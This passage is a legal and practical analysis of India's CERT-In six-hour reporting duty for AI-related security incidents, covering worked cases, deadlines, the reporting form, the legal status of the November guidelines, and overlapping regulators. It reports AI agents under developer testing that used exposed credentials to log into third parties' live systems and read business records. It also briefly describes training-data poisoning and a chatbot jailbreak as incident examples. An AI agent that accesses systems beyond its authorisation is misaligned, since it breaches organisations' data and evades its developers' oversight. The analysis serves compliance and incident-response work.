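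A poisoned file is harder to classify because it depends on how the file arrived. Suppose a hospital group is training a model to read scans, and during a final check its engineers find a file in which someone has swapped the labels for healthy and diseased lungs. If an intruder changed the file on the group's server, the group has suffered an intrusion and an unauthorised change to its data. It should report within six hours under all three tests, even though the model was never used on patients.

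If the engineers downloaded the file from a public collection that someone else had poisoned, nobody broke into the hospital group's systems. The file may still count as "malicious/suspicious activities" affecting an AI system under Annexure I, but it probably meets none of the severity conditions. Under the November wording, the group would have to decide whether a failed attack is an incident. The legal definition covers suspected events, but it also requires a result such as an unauthorised change to data, and here the group's own staff added the file. Raju and Ravindran would class this as a near miss.

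In the third case, a user "jailbreaks" a public chatbot (gets around its safeguards) and makes it write abusive poems about a politician. No data leaves the company. Read literally, Annexure I covers this as a malicious activity affecting an AI application, and the user has arguably made unauthorised use of a computer. The FAQ conditions would usually exclude it, unless the chatbot's answers put someone in danger, for example by explaining how to make a poison.

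If the company's own testers find the bypass, however, it counts as a vulnerability, because they had permission to try. CERT-In wrote in the FAQs that reporting a vulnerability unconnected with an incident "is not mandatory". A company may therefore go for weeks without having to tell CERT-In that it knows a safeguard can fail, and then face a six-hour deadline the first time an outsider exploits the flaw.

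A lender might find that its model rejects applicants from certain districts more often than their repayment records justify. Annexure I doesn't cover this, because nobody has attacked the model or acted suspiciously. It could well be an incident under the OECD's definition, as a violation of rights, and it certainly would be under Raju and Ravindran's. If the lender later found that an outsider had altered the training data to produce the bias, the same pattern of rejections would become a security matter.

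In the payment fraud, a criminal clones a finance director's voice from recordings of public speeches, phones the accounts department and persuades staff to transfer money to a new supplier. The company uses no AI, so the AI entry in Annexure I doesn't apply. The entry on spoofing probably does, because CERT-In describes spoofing as a person or program masquerading as another "by falsifying data" to gain an illegitimate advantage. The entry on digital payments fits less well, because the payment system worked as it should and a deceived employee ordered the transfer.

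The call may not be a cyber security incident, because the criminal never gained access to a computer. It also doesn't clearly meet any of the FAQ conditions. Phone fraud may be frequent, but CERT-In's examples of frequent incidents are intrusions into computers and websites. If the call meets none of the conditions, the company would have only the older duty to report as early as possible, unless the cloned voice is enough to make the fraud "AI-related" under the November guidelines.

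In the last case, an AI developer is testing how well its agent can research companies online. The agent finds a manufacturer's database password in a public code repository, logs in and reads the sales files. This is unauthorised access, and probably a data breach too, because an agent usually reads a file by sending its contents to a model on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. The manufacturer must report the incident when it learns of it, even if it has no AI systems of its own. The developer may also have to report it, since the duty falls on every organisation that notices an incident.

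In another FAQ answer, CERT-In tells intermediaries, which include online platforms, to also report types of incident not listed in Annexure I, depending on their "nature, severity and impact". For example, a social network that discovered a large deepfake campaign might have to report it even if it fitted no entry in the annexure. CERT-In doesn't attach the six-hour limit to these reports.

### Broad and narrow readings

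The word "all" supports a broad reading. Annexure I has included attacks on AI systems since 2022, so a clause limited to the existing list would add nothing for most companies. CERT-In also has good reason to want more reports, because it learned of the agent incidents in its October advisory from AI developers and its own investigations, not from the victims. CERT-In says that agent tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours in one criminal campaign. Reports of seemingly minor events could also help other organisations, since a trick that defeats one bank's chatbot may work on every chatbot built on the same model.

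However, CERT-In often restates old duties in new documents. The November guidelines repeat the 2022 requirements on 180-day logs and synchronised clocks, so they may well repeat the reporting duty too. According to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), the agency's May 2026 blueprint had already restated the 2022 deadline for "prescribed" incidents, meaning those on the list.

The narrow reading also fits CERT-In's job. Every specific task that the Information Technology Act gives the agency concerns cyber incidents or information security, and it has no obvious way to respond to an unfair loan decision. CERT-In found that the root weaknesses in recent agent incidents were "conventional", such as exposed credentials, which the older entries in Annexure I already address. Bias and fairness are among the nine audit domains, but an auditor can examine a lending model once a year without anyone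 having to report its faults within six hours.

The most natural reading requires an incident to be both "AI-related" and a "security" incident. It would include security incidents in which AI was the target or the attacker's tool, or in which an agent acted without authorisation, and would exclude errors that compromise neither systems nor data. For most serious attacks, this reading gives the same result as Annexure I. It would also cover the cloned-voice fraud if deceiving an employee by phone counts as a security incident.

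The larger uncertainty is whether the FAQ severity conditions still apply. CERT-In wrote them for the 2022 list, and "all" could mean that AI incidents no longer have to meet them. A company with a popular chatbot might then have to report every successful jailbreak, however trivial, and there could be hundreds a day. If the conditions do apply, the company could leave out most of those and report the ones that exposed data or endangered someone.

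## When the six hours begin and what has to be sent

Suppose a bank's chatbot begins showing customers one another's account records. At 19:00 the AI company that supplies the chatbot's model emails the bank a warning, at 22:10 the bank's monitoring software raises an alert, and at 01:30 an analyst confirms the leak. The bank's report to CERT-In is due by 01:00, 04:10 or 07:30, depending on which of these events starts the six hours. If the analyst emails CERT-In at 01:35, the bank is 35 minutes late counting from the supplier's warning, but almost six hours early counting from the analyst's confirmation.

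Under the 2022 Directions, the six hours start with notice of the incident, but CERT-In did not define "notice" in the Directions or the FAQs. Business Standard's coverage of the November guidelines does not include a starting point, so the 2022 wording remains the best guide.

### The email, the alert and the analyst

The vendor's email is the best-supported starting point. CERT-In restated the 2022 duty in its June guidelines for equipment makers and technology suppliers, *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026), and gave the starting point as noticing incidents "or being informed about them". The vendor informed the bank at 19:00, which makes the deadline 01:00.

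This assumes the vendor's email to the bank described an incident, such as the chatbot showing customers other people's balances. If the vendor wrote only that a flaw in its software could let users see other people's data, it described a vulnerability, which nobody has to report on its own. A vague message about "unusual outputs" is harder to classify, because it gives the bank a reason to investigate but doesn't identify the problem.

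If the email went to an account manager who had left for the day and nobody else read it, the bank might argue that it noticed nothing until 22:10. The Directions place the duty on the organisation and don't specify whose knowledge counts. CERT-In could reply that a bank shouldn't gain time by leaving a mailbox unattended. It could also check when the message arrived, since it tells organisations to keep mail-server logs.

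The case for starting the six-hour period at the automatic alert is weaker. Monitoring software produces many false alarms, and if each one started the period, a bank would have to investigate or report all of them by the deadline. But the bank installed the software to detect such incidents, and an alert that account numbers are appearing in the wrong customers' chats is at least grounds for suspicion. CERT-In hasn't explained whether an organisation notices an incident when its software flags it or only when an employee reads the alert. Without the vendor's email, the bank would have been wise to treat 04:10 as its deadline.

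The analyst's confirmation at 01:30 is the least likely starting point, because the legal definition of an incident includes suspected events. The analyst does need time to check whether a record on the screen belongs to a real customer, since language models sometimes invent plausible details. Comparing the record with the bank's database would settle that, but it should take minutes, not the three hours and twenty minutes between the alert and the confirmation.

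The bank should therefore aim for 01:00 and report what it suspects.

### Who decides, and how to reach CERT-In

CERT-In does not specify in the Directions or the FAQs who within an organisation decides that an event is an incident. With AI systems, the first person to notice a problem often works outside the security team. A customer might tell the call centre that the chatbot greeted her by someone else's name. The call centre passes the complaint to the team that maintains the chatbot, which records it as a wrong answer to fix in the next release. By the time a security analyst hears about it, the six hours may have passed.

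According to Khaitan & Co's *Frontier AI Risk Defence*, CERT-In's advisory of 26 April 2026 on AI-driven attacks recommended that organisations identify technical, regulatory and legal contacts in advance, and train staff with realistic scenarios and clear rules on whom to alert. The law firm thinks many existing plans will fall short because they assume a response takes days and leave legal and regulatory work for a later phase. A bank with such a plan would probably miss a deadline of 01:00. It could instead authorise the analyst on duty to send a first report and have its lawyers review the follow-up in the morning.

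CERT-In accepts reports by email, fax and a toll-free telephone line. Trusted Introducer, a directory of incident response teams, lists CERT-In's working hours as 24x7, and the Directions allow no extra time for nights or holidays. A phone call at 00:50 would meet the deadline, though the bank would be wise to send an email afterwards as a dated record.

The bank should also register a point of contact with CERT-In before any incident, giving the person's name, job title, address, email and telephone numbers. CERT-In sends its questions and orders to that person, so an out-of-date entry could delay the bank by several hours.

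### The reporting form

CERT-In's *Incident Reporting Form* (2022) is short. The reporter gives its contact details and states whether the incident affects it or another organisation. It then chooses from 21 boxes, one for each type of incident in Annexure I and one for "other". The remaining fields cover whether the affected system is critical to the organisation's mission, some technical details of that system if they are "readily available", and a brief description of what happened.

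According to a note on the *Incident Reporting Form*, using the form is optional, and organisations may send the information in the body of an email or in any other readable format, although Chambers describes the official template as the way to notify CERT-In. Business Standard mentions no separate form for AI incidents under the November guidelines. Since the 2022 form already has a box for AI, organisations will presumably keep using it.

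Most of the form's fields suit a conventional computer better than a chatbot running on a rented model, as the table shows for the bank.

| Field | Difficulty | What the bank could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Incident type | The AI box covers attacks and suspicious activity, not accidents | "Data Leak", and the AI box too if someone may have tricked the chatbot |
| IP address and operating system | The bank doesn't know which of the vendor's machines ran the model | Details of its own chatbot server |
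| Make, model and cloud details | "Model" here means a model of equipment | The vendor, and the name and version of the AI model |
| Location of affected system | The vendor may use data centres in several countries | The location of its own server, and the vendor's region if known |
| Brief description | Prompts, answers and the chatbot's permissions have no fields of their own | A sample exchange without customers' details, and a list of the records the chatbot could reach |

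The wording of the AI box could also lead CERT-In to undercount AI incidents. If the bank's leak was an accident, the bank would correctly tick "Data Leak" and leave the AI box empty. Anyone who later counted AI incidents by that box would miss the leak.

CERT-In's *Incident Reporting Form* has no field for when the incident happened or when the organisation discovered it, although the deadline depends on when it was discovered. An earlier version had fields for both. The bank should include the times of the email, the alert and the confirmation in its description, because CERT-In could not otherwise tell from the form whether the report was on time.

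The earlier form also suited a chatbot poorly in other ways. It had a long list of symptoms to tick, such as system crashes, new user accounts and changes in file lengths, but none resembled a model giving answers it shouldn't. It measured scale by the number of affected computers, in bands of 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and more than 100, although the bank's chatbot might run on one server and expose thousands of customers. Neither version has a field for the number of people affected, so the bank would have to add that to its description as well. According to Chambers, an incident notification includes the kinds of data and people affected, the steps taken to limit the damage, and the contact details of the security or data protection officer.

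### What can wait

The bank won't know most of this by 01:00, but its first report can be incomplete. A useful one could be four sentences long: the chatbot has shown some customers other people's account records, the bank learned of it at 19:00, it has switched off account look-ups, and a named employee will answer questions overnight. The bank can later report the cause, the number of customers affected, and whether anyone provoked the leak deliberately.

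Read literally, CERT-In's Directions require the bank to attach up to 180 days of logs to a report that it has six hours to write. But CERT-In accepts incomplete reports, which suggests that the logs can come later. The 2022 form also has no field for logs, whereas the earlier form had a question about whether the reporter was submitting them. Because a chatbot's logs may contain thousands of private conversations, the bank would do better to preserve all of them immediately and ask CERT-In which entries it needs.

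### What CERT-In does with a report

Vikaspedia's *Report vulnerabilities to CERT-In*, a web page that credits CERT-In as its source, describes how CERT-In handles a report. CERT-In first verifies that the report is authentic, then analyses it to decide whether an incident has occurred. If one has, CERT-In assigns a tracking number, sends it to the reporter as an acknowledgement and appoints a team if necessary.

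This order of events is another reason not to wait for the analyst. CERT-In expects to decide for itself whether there was an incident, so it must also expect some false alarms. The bank would lose little by reporting a leak if the records turned out to be invented.

The team helps with identification, containment, eradication and recovery. For the chatbot, identification would mean finding out whose records it had shown and securing the evidence. The bank could contain the leak by cutting off its access to the account database. Eradication would mean fixing whatever let it fetch the wrong records, and recovery would mean reconnecting the chatbot after tests.

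CERT-In provides this help only as advice and doesn't send anyone to the site. It prioritizes severe incidents, so a bank with a small leak may have to do most of the work itself. According to PIB, the agency also uses its forensic capabilities to support investigations and law enforcement.

A report can also lead to compulsory demands. Under the Directions, CERT-In may order an organisation to act or supply information, and it sets the format and deadline. It can require information in near real time. If the bank misses such a deadline, it breaches the Directions even if it filed its original report on time. CERT-In said in the FAQs that it would request information case by case, not as a standing arrangement, and that only officials ranked deputy secretary or above could call for logs.

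According to Chambers, CERT-In expects updates as more information becomes available. Operators of "protected systems", a category for critical infrastructure, generally also write a post-incident report on the root cause and corrective measures, and some must commission an outside audit to check the repairs. Neither the Directions nor the FAQs set a deadline for a final report or describe how CERT-In closes a case. For an ordinary company, the case may end when the agency stops asking questions.

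### Incidents that nobody notices

Unlike the bank, which had a vendor and a monitoring tool to warn it, the organisations in CERT-In's advisory of 15 October 2026 (CIAD-2026-0049) did not detect the incidents on their own. Several AI developers had told the agency that their agents had reached live systems during research and evaluation on the internet. The agents had read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They had used exposed credentials, connection settings, and cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. In separate operations, agents worked out the same exposed credential again and reused it.

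The developers discovered the access in internal reviews and then disclosed it. In its account, CERT-In does not name the developers or the organisations. It also gives no dates, so it isn't possible to tell how long the access went unnoticed.

Nobody detected it, probably in part because a login with a valid password looks like normal use. In its FAQs, CERT-In recommends recording successful events as well as unsuccessful ones. A company that logged only failed logins might have had no trace of such a visit. Even with complete logs, someone would have had to ask why a known account was reading sales files from an unfamiliar address.

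In the same advisory, CERT-In describes a separate, deliberate campaign that it found by searching for intruders itself. Criminals seeking money attacked Indian organisations with publicly available AI tools built for security testing. CERT-In saw many copies of these tools, some rebranded, running in several countries. The tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. In some operations, several agents worked in parallel for hours or days. Victims who repaired only part of the damage suffered another, larger attack within days.

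The six hours start when an organisation notices an incident or is told about it, so they never start for an incident that nobody notices. For the organisations the developers' agents had entered, the six hours could begin only when someone told them. If CERT-In had told them, they would have had to report to CERT-In within six hours what it already knew, because the Directions make no exception for this.

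The rule may reward poor monitoring, since an organisation that detects fewer incidents has fewer deadlines to meet. CERT-In responds in its FAQs that organisations "need to deploy appropriate security controls" to detect incidents, but it sets no standard there for how quickly they should detect them.

When the attacker uses agents, even a promptly detected attack may be reported too late to prevent the damage. If an attack takes four hours and the victim notices after three, a report sent at the six-hour deadline reaches CERT-In five hours after the damage is complete. The report could still be useful, because the criminals returned to some victims within days. CERT-In could help the victim close the remaining gaps before a second attack and warn other organisations about the method.

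### When several firms are involved

Suppose the bank deploys a chatbot using a model rented from a provider in the United States, which runs the model on a cloud company's servers. Each of the three firms must report any incident it notices.

If the bank has given the chatbot access to too many records, the provider and the cloud company may see nothing unusual, and only the bank has to report. If a fault in the provider's software mixes up different users' conversations, the provider will probably notice first. It then has six hours to tell CERT-In, and each Indian customer it warns has six hours from the warning to do the same. If the cloud company finds an intruder on the machine that runs the model, all three firms may report at different times.

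CERT-In would then receive three partial accounts of one incident. The bank can identify the affected customers, the provider can explain how the model behaved, and the cloud company has the records of who accessed the machine. The provider could name the bank and tick the box for an incident that affects another organisation. That would help CERT-In connect the reports, but the bank would still have to file its own.

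The duty extends to foreign firms. Service providers that serve users in India but have no physical presence there must designate a point of contact. Conventus Law takes this to mean a contact in India, though CERT-In's FAQ answer doesn't specify a location.

CERT-In complicates this in its October advisory by calling the AI developers' disclosures "voluntary". Read literally, the Directions required the developers to report, because they had noticed unauthorised access to Indian systems. CERT-In may have meant only that they came forward before anyone asked, or it may be unsure whether a developer, perhaps one based abroad, has to report an intrusion into someone else's system. Either way, Indian authorities would find it hard to prosecute a company with no staff or assets in India, so the bank can't count on a foreign provider to report.

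CERT-In's June 2026 guidelines cover the relationship between suppliers and customers. They are addressed to domestic and global technology providers "operating in India", including cloud companies and suppliers of software and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another. A company that rents out an AI model through an API would fit that description, although it's unclear whether having Indian customers is enough to count as operating in India.

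As soon as such a provider discovers a security incident affecting a product in use, CERT-In wants it to notify the affected organisations, preserve the evidence and offer guidance on containment. It should also identify indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack that other organisations can search for, such as an intruder's network address. The provider should send affected Indian organisations a preliminary notice "at the earliest possible stage", with a copy to CERT-In, and follow up with the root cause and forensic findings as soon as reasonably practicable. If customer data or credentials have leaked, or an attacker has used AI to exploit a flaw, it should send regular updates until recovery is complete.

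Copying CERT-In on the vendor's warning could settle the dispute over the bank's deadline. If the vendor had copied the agency on its 19:00 email, CERT-In would have known when the warning went out and could have expected the bank's report by 01:00.

However, the copy may not count as the vendor's own report. CERT-In states the six-hour duty separately in the June guidelines and gives vendors a different email address from the one for incident reports, so a careful vendor would write to both addresses.

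CERT-In says vendors "should" notify customers but sets no time limit in hours, so the bank would need to put one in its contract. It could require the vendor to call a staffed security desk within an hour of suspecting a leak, and to supply the relevant logs and a contact number that is answered at night. CERT-In also recommends that vendors give Indian customers an inventory of the AI components in their products, which would help the bank state on the form which model it was using. If a vendor takes five hours to pass on a warning, the bank still has its full six hours to report, but its customers' records may stay exposed during the delay.

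## Whether the November rule is binding and what it adds to the 2022 duty

Hindustan Times reports that CERT-In named no legal provision, start date or sanction in the November guidelines. If so, the document is only guidance, and a company risks prosecution for reporting late only where the 2022 Directions already required a report. The new clause could still affect companies by changing how CERT-In interprets the Directions and what auditors, customers and courts expect.

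### The missing legal basis

The lack of a penalty clause matters least, because disobeying a direction is punishable under section 70B(7) whether or not the direction mentions the penalty. The lack of a start date is harder to reconcile with a binding order, because a prosecutor would have to show that the duty was in force on the day of the incident. Advice needs no start date, since people can follow it as soon as they read it. CERT-In gave most organisations sixty days to prepare for the 2022 Directions.

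The most important omission from the November guideline is subsection (6), CERT-In's power to give orders, which it cited in the title of the 2022 Directions. Indian courts don't usually strike down an official act just for failing to cite the right power, so the omission would not stop the guideline from being binding if it were plainly an order in every other respect. But courts read criminal provisions narrowly, and a defendant facing a prison term could argue that CERT-In never told anyone the guideline was an order.

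CERT-In's website also lists guidelines separately from directions under section 70B. The November document appears as *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security Auditing Guidelines*, alongside the guidelines for smart cities and satellite communication. A website menu has no legal effect, but it shows how the agency classifies its own work. India has no comprehensive AI law, as Chambers notes, so the guidelines cannot get legal force from one.

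### Old duty, new duty or advice

If the six-hour clause only restates the 2022 duty, it binds companies only because the 2022 Directions do. CERT-In restated the duty in its June 2026 guidelines for technology suppliers. In most of that document, CERT-In writes that suppliers "should" or "are advised to" do something. For the six-hour rule, it writes that incidents "are required to be reported" and cites the 2022 order by number and date, so suppliers can tell that this requirement is backed by law.

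Business Standard does not mention the November clause citing the 2022 Directions, though a short news report could easily have left that out. If the clause does cite them, it almost certainly restates the 2022 duty, and "all AI-related security incidents" is loose shorthand for the AI incidents on the 2022 list.

CERT-In may instead have meant to create a wider duty, without the list in Annexure I or the severity conditions in the FAQs. It has the power to do so, because section 70B does not limit its directions to the twenty types of incident it chose in 2022. It could issue a new direction with a longer list, or no list, as long as the incidents concerned cyber security.

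CERT-In does not appear to have used the power, which is a problem for this reading. Defenders of the wider duty would have to argue that a document's substance matters more than its title. The clause does resemble an order, since it sets a deadline in hours and, in Business Standard's paraphrase, uses the word "must". But subsection (4)(e) expressly lets CERT-In issue guidelines on the "reporting of cyber incidents", so Parliament expected the agency to give advice about reporting, and it attached the criminal penalty only to directions and requests for information. If every firmly worded guideline counted as a direction, the separate power to issue guidelines would have little purpose.

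The clause fits the statute better if read as two parts: reporting within six hours is compulsory for any incident in Annexure I, and reporting anything else is recommended. This reading also explains why CERT-In could publish the guidelines without a legal basis or a start date.

In an advisory issued on 20 November 2026, CERT-In reported that attackers were using AI agents for "automated reconnaissance", a search for exposed systems and possible ways in. Their targets included companies, government bodies and research institutions. Some of this activity might fall outside Annexure I, which lists probing only of critical networks and systems. If an agent scans a university's library servers and fails to get in, the 2022 duty probably doesn't apply. The November clause might apply if the attacker's use of AI makes the scan "AI-related" and a failed attempt counts as an incident. But the clause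 is advice, so it wouldn't require the university to report the scan.

The clause may also cover a few bodies that the 2022 Directions do not. An unincorporated charity that does no commercial or professional work may not be a "body corporate", in which case the Directions do not require it to report within six hours unless it is a service provider or falls into another category. It would still be one of the "private entities" in Business Standard's account, but the new deadline would be only advice for it too.

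### The severity conditions

The severity conditions appear only in the FAQs, and the Directions set no threshold. CERT-In can therefore drop the conditions for AI incidents in a guideline, without issuing a new direction, because the FAQs and the guideline are both non-binding.

This could leave a company worse off. For example, a user might trick an online shop's chatbot into writing insults. Before November, the shop could decide not to report the incident within six hours, citing CERT-In's explanation that only more serious incidents were urgent. CERT-In could now reply that it has since asked companies to report all AI incidents, and that the Directions always covered this one.

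The shop would still have a defence, because neither newspaper reports that CERT-In withdrew the FAQ answer, and the agency promised in the same FAQs to use its powers when non-compliance is deliberate. But the shop could no longer rely on the answer with much confidence. Although the November clause does not bind anyone itself, it could remove an excuse for breaking the binding 2022 order, and this may be its most important legal effect.

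### What a company could be penalised for

A company could face prosecution under section 70B(7) for failing to report a listed incident within six hours, even if the incident was an attack on an AI system that it had classified as low-risk. It could also face prosecution for deleting its logs too early or letting its clocks drift, because the Directions' duties to keep logs and synchronise clocks extend to AI applications.

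The November wording on logs is narrower than the 2022 order in one respect. Business Standard reports that the 180-day requirement applies to enterprises "conducting AI security audits". A company that skips the audit must still meet the requirement under the 2022 order.

The Act sets no direct penalty for putting a system in the wrong risk tier, leaving fairness out of an audit or failing to keep a record of training data. CERT-In could still impose these requirements on individual organisations by order. For example, after a data-poisoning attack on a hospital's model, it could order the hospital under subsection (6) to hand over its training-data records by Friday. Refusing would be an offence. The legal position would be less clear if the hospital had never kept the records, because it would be failing to provide information that didn't exist.

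### The July 2025 audit policy

CERT-In said much more about its authority in an earlier document, the *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025). These guidelines cover security audits in general and include a section on their legal basis. There, CERT-In cites its task of issuing guidelines, rule 9 of the 2013 Rules (which makes it responsible for security assurance and audit), its power to give directions and the penalty for disobeying them. It then declares the guidelines "binding" on empanelled auditors and on "auditee entities covered under the relevant provisions".

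That declaration is less clear than it looks, because CERT-In cites both its power to issue guidelines and its power to give directions without specifying which one it is using. It also doesn't identify "the relevant provisions", which could cover every organisation to which CERT-In can give directions, or only those that some other law requires to have an audit. Two pages later, it describes the policy as intended for organisations that are "required to or are seeking to" assess their security, which includes those that choose to have an audit without being ordered to.

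The position of auditors is simpler because they agree to CERT-In's conditions in return for its approval, so the agency can hold them to those conditions without prosecuting anyone. A later section of the policy covers the consequences of non-compliance, and its heading mentions both the guidelines and the terms of empanelment. This suggests that auditors are at least one of the section's main targets.

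Commentators have largely accepted the claim that the policy is binding. *Comprehensive Guidelines for Cybersecurity Audits*, by the compliance firm Lawrbit, calls its contents "detailed, enforceable rules" and contrasts them with broad advisories. *How CERT-In's Latest Guidelines Will Shape Cyber Audits in India*, by the consultancy Tsaaro, repeats that the policy binds auditors and the audited bodies covered by section 70B, and adds that organisations that volunteer for an audit may also come under it. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva traces the policy to section 70B as a whole, which doesn't settle the question, because the section contains both powers.

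An agency can't extend a criminal penalty by calling a guideline binding. If an audited company went to court, CERT-In's declaration that the policy is binding would matter mainly as evidence that CERT-In meant it as a direction. Going by Hindustan Times' account, the November guidelines lack even a statement of the legal powers they were issued under, which would support such an argument.

The press coverage of the 2025 policy is also a reason for caution about the word "must" in the November clause. In *Cert-In Makes Annual Cybersecurity Audit Mandatory for Firms* (Business Standard), Aryan (2025) reported that CERT-In had made a yearly third-party audit compulsory, in the first such directive for the private sector. CERT-In's own wording, in the policy's section on scope, was softer. It wrote that audited organisations "are expected to ensure" a comprehensive audit at least once a year.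 Aryan also wrote the newspaper's report on the November guidelines, so the six-hour clause may likewise be softer than his paraphrase.

The 2025 policy does little to clarify the six-hour rule. None of its twenty section headings concerns incident reporting, and any duty to report would still come from the 2022 Directions. However, according to the law firm AZB & Partners (2025), the policy covers audits of AI systems, so the November guidelines may serve as detailed instructions for one type of audit that CERT-In already regulates. An empanelled auditor might then have to follow them under the terms of its approval, even though the company it audits does not have to.

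### The May 2026 blueprint

The blueprint on AI-assisted attacks is a closer precedent for the six-hour clause because CERT-In addressed the same deadline there less than six months earlier. The law firm JSA (2026) mentions CERT-In's powers to issue both guidelines and directions, but it describes the blueprint's contents as recommendations. They include approval policies for AI tools, risk assessments and staff training on recognising deepfakes. CERT-In itself titled one chapter "Recommended Implementation Roadmap".

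Khaitan & Co, by contrast, discusses the blueprint's reporting passage under the heading "Mandatory Incident Reporting". The two firms don't contradict each other, because Khaitan & Co is referring to the mandatory duty in the 2022 Directions, and the rest of the blueprint is advice.

The same approach works for the November guidelines. In the blueprint, CERT-In expressly tied the reporting duty to the Directions, so readers could look up its limits there. If the November clause doesn't refer to them, readers have to work out for themselves which parts are required and which are only advice.

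Recommendations can also become orders later. Khaitan & Co wrote of possible regulatory intervention when discussing the blueprint, and CERT-In could make the wider part of the November clause binding with a one-page direction. The rule MeitY was considering in August might have a similar effect for intermediaries.

### How guidance can bind in practice

A company that treats the guidelines as optional may still face pressure to follow them, probably first from auditors. Under the 2025 policy, an auditor records a "non-conformity" when a practice falls short of prescribed standards, regulatory requirements or the company's own internal policies. If a company has no procedure for reporting AI incidents at night, an auditor using the November guidelines could record that as a non-conformity. The company would then need to fix the problem before getting a closure report, which CERT-In defines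 as a report that all findings "have been addressed, remediated, or closed".

The auditor has reason to be strict because it needs CERT-In's approval. It must also support its findings with verifiable evidence, so it may ask for records of past incidents and when they were reported. That could uncover an old, unreported attack on an AI system. If the attack is on the 2022 list, the company has six hours to report it after the auditor brings it to the company's notice.

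JSA notes that CERT-In uses the blueprint to encourage continuous audits by empanelled firms, in line with the 2025 policy. A company that follows the blueprint may therefore end up with an auditor who applies the November guidelines, although no law required the company to hire one.

A government contract can require a supplier to follow CERT-In's guidance, even if the guidance isn't binding by itself. For example, a ministry that buys a chatbot could require the supplier to report every AI security incident to CERT-In within six hours, including those outside Annexure I. If the supplier reported late, the ministry could use the contract's remedies, such as withholding payment or ending the contract. At least one contract for auditing government applications already requires the auditor to follow the 2025 policy.

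Sector regulators may demand audits more often than once a year under the 2025 policy, Aryan reported. A financial regulator could also require banks to follow the November guidelines as a condition of their licences. A bank that ignored the guidelines would then be breaking the regulator's rule and would face its penalties, whether or not a court considered CERT-In's document binding.

The guidelines might also affect lawsuits. If customers sue a bank over a leak from its chatbot, a court may ask what a careful bank would have done, and the customers' lawyers can cite the guidelines as the government's answer. The bank could reply that its own precautions were just as good. The customers would also have to prove that the bank's lapse caused their loss. That would be difficult if the lapse was a late report, because CERT-In might not have been able to stop the leak, but easier if the bank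 had never tested the chatbot and an ordinary test would have exposed the flaw.

Indian lawyers and companies are still working out how such cases should be decided when several firms supply parts of an AI agent. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, published a discussion paper on the question in October 2026 and invited comments from industry, according to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026). The paper examines how existing legal doctrines apply when agents act on their own and something goes wrong. While the question remains open, both sides in a dispute are likely to consider a written government standard.

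### The enforcement record

It is unclear whether anyone has been punished under section 70B(7) for failing to report an incident on time. The official documents and legal commentary cited here mention no prosecution or fine, but they don't survey court records. The review committee could also decide against prosecution without the public learning of the case. The yearly incident total that PIB publishes doesn't show how many reports were late.

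CERT-In described the AI developers' October disclosures as voluntary, which is a small indication of its approach. Prosecuting one developer for a late report could discourage others from coming forward.

### The 2022 Directions and the November guidelines compared

The November column follows the press reports.

| | 2022 Directions | November guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Section 70B(6), the power to give directions | None stated; probably section 70B(4)(e), the power to issue guidelines |
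| Bodies covered | Service providers, intermediaries, data centres, bodies corporate and government organisations | Government and private bodies |
| Incidents | Twenty types, including attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI systems; the FAQs add severity conditions | All AI-related security incidents; no list or severity conditions reported |
| Trigger | Noticing the incident or being told of it | None reported |
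| Deadline | Six hours | Six hours |
| Logs | 180 days for all information and communication systems, with synchronised clocks | 180 days for enterprises conducting AI security audits, with clocks synchronised across all AI components |
| Sanction | Up to one year in prison, a fine of up to one crore (10 million) rupees, or both | None stated; the 2022 penalty applies where the Directions also require the report |

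## Other reporting deadlines in India and abroad

A bank that reports a chatbot leak to CERT-In usually has to file at least one more report. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which supervises banks, has its own six-hour rule, and other regulators' rules can apply depending on whose data leaked and from which system. From May 2027, the bank will also have to inform a data protection regulator and every affected customer.

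### Financial regulators and critical infrastructure

The Reserve Bank of India's directions of 31 July 2026 require commercial banks to report cyber incidents within six hours of detection. Banks must report to DAKSH, the RBI's online supervision system, and also "pro-actively notify CERT-In". The RBI's 2016 cybersecurity framework already asked banks to report within two to six hours, though the industry body DSCI describes the new timelines as considerably tighter.

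The RBI's duty is probably wider than CERT-In's. In its parallel directions for payments banks, which take deposits but do not lend, the Reserve Bank of India (2026) defines a cyber incident as any event in a computer system that harms the security of data, devices or software, even if nobody acted maliciously, and includes IT incidents in the term. If the same definition applies to commercial banks, they must report a chatbot that leaks records because of a faulty update. The RBI's reporting clause has no list of incident types and no severity conditions. The uncertain scope of CERT-In's November clause therefore matters less for a bank, because the RBI will expect reports of most of the doubtful cases anyway.

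The RBI also issued the payments-bank directions under named statutory powers and with immediate effect. The November guidelines, as the press describes them, name no such powers and did not take effect immediately.

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates stock exchanges, brokers, mutual funds and similar firms. Its 2024 Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience Framework requires them to report an incident to SEBI within six hours of noticing it or being told of it. The rule covers banks only for business that SEBI regulates, such as holding customers' shares in electronic form.

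SEBI also sets disclosure rules for listed companies, including most large banks. If a cyber incident is material to investors, the company must tell the stock exchanges within 12 hours if it originated inside the company, or 24 hours if it originated outside. The company must also include cyber incidents and data losses in its quarterly corporate governance report. Unlike a report to CERT-In, these disclosures are public.

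The 2023 cybersecurity guidelines of the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India (IRDAI) also require insurers to report an incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it, with a copy to IRDAI. If a bank sells an insurer's policies through its chatbot and tells the insurer that policyholders' records have leaked, that notice could trigger the insurer's duty to report.

The National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) deals with "protected systems", computers that the government has designated because their failure would harm the country, including core banking systems at some large banks. The government's 2018 rules for these systems call for operators to report incidents to NCIIPC in a timely way but don't set a deadline in hours. Each operator works out the procedure with the centre, and according to Chambers, notifications go through the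 channels in the operator's cyber crisis management plan. The operator must still report to CERT-In within six hours.

### Data protection duties from May 2027

The Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act, 2023 will also require the "data fiduciary", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to report breaches of that data. In the chatbot case, the data fiduciary is the bank. The company that supplies the model would normally be a "data processor", acting on the bank's behalf, and would not itself have to notify the regulator.

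The details are in rule 7 of MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025). On becoming aware of a breach, the bank must do three things:

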